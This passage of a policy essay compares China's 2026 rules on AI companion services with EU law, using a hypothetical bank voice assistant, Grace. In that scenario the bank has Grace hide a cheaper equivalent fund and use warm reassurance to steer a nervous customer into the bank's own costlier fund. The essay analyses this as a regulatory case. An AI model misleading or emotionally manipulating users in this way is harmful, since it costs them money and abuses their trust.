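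The final version of China's rules is much closer to covering only companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service and question-answering systems that don't do this.

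Providers within its scope must tell users that they are interacting with an AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, providers must repeat that message in pop-ups and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. They may not foster emotional dependence or cater to users excessively, which could include some forms of sycophancy. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests.

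The measures therefore address identity and manipulation, and restrict style more directly than the EU's notice requirement. Unusually, they also require a provider that detects a risk of major property loss to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The fines are small. A firm that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if it endangers people's lives or health. The authorities can also order the firm to stop providing the service, which would worry a large bank more than the fines.

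### A named voice assistant that favours its bank's fund

Suppose a European bank gives Grace a natural-sounding voice. Each conversation opens with "I'm Grace, the bank's AI assistant." When Maya says she is afraid of investing, Grace warmly reassures her and recommends Horizon, which in this version is the bank's own fund. Meridian, another company's fund, tracks the same index and is sold in the same app. The bank earns more from Horizon and has instructed Grace not to mention Meridian. Horizon's higher fee would leave Maya with about 15% less after 20 years than she would have in Meridian.

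| Step | What the bank does | EU rules | China's measures, if they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Opens with an AI notice | Notice required, reminders likely | Notice required |
| Style | Uses a name, a natural voice and warmth | Allowed | Allowed unless it fosters dependence |
| Conflict of interest | Hides its interest in Horizon | Likely breach of MiFID II | No specific duty |
| Suitability | Ignores a cheaper equivalent | Likely breach of MiFID II | No specific duty |
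| Manipulation | Uses reassurance to help sell Horizon | Banned only if all four conditions hold | Banned if it leads to an unreasonable, harmful decision |

The opening sentence meets the basic duty to disclose that the adviser is a machine. The bank would probably have to repeat that disclosure in a long conversation about investing. If Maya asked whether Grace had money in Horizon too, the reply would have to make clear that Grace is software.

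The bank's clearest problems are that it didn't tell Maya it earns more from Horizon and didn't compare cheaper equivalents, which it has to consider even though an index fund suits a 20-year goal. Disclosure would help with the conflict, but conflict-of-interest notices had no clear effect on chatbot users in the two experiments that tested them.

It is much less certain whether the bank has broken the manipulation ban. Warmth alone would not count as a manipulative technique. But if Grace also called Horizon "low-cost" and concealed Meridian, a regulator could argue that the bank had misled Maya and kept her from making an informed decision. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options. The bank could reply that the fees were in the official documents and that Maya might have chosen Horizon anyway. The regulator would also have to show that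 losing 15% of a long-term investment is significant harm. Acting under MiFID II or consumer law would probably be easier.

If a Chinese bank offered Grace, whether the ban on emotional manipulation applied would depend on how people used the service. A few reassuring sentences in answer to a question about funds probably would not count as ongoing emotional interaction. Calling Maya every evening to ask about her money worries might, and the ban would then apply.

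If the European bank removes the name, the natural voice and the sympathy but keeps the instruction to hide Meridian, it would satisfy most of Shneiderman's demands, but Maya would still lose 15% by following the advice. If it keeps the warm voice but has Grace compare the two fees and disclose which fund belongs to the bank, Maya can see that Meridian is the better choice. The sales instruction therefore matters more than the voice here. The voice could matter more if the bank were loyal but its adviser made a mistake that nobody at the bank noticed, because then only Maya could catch it.
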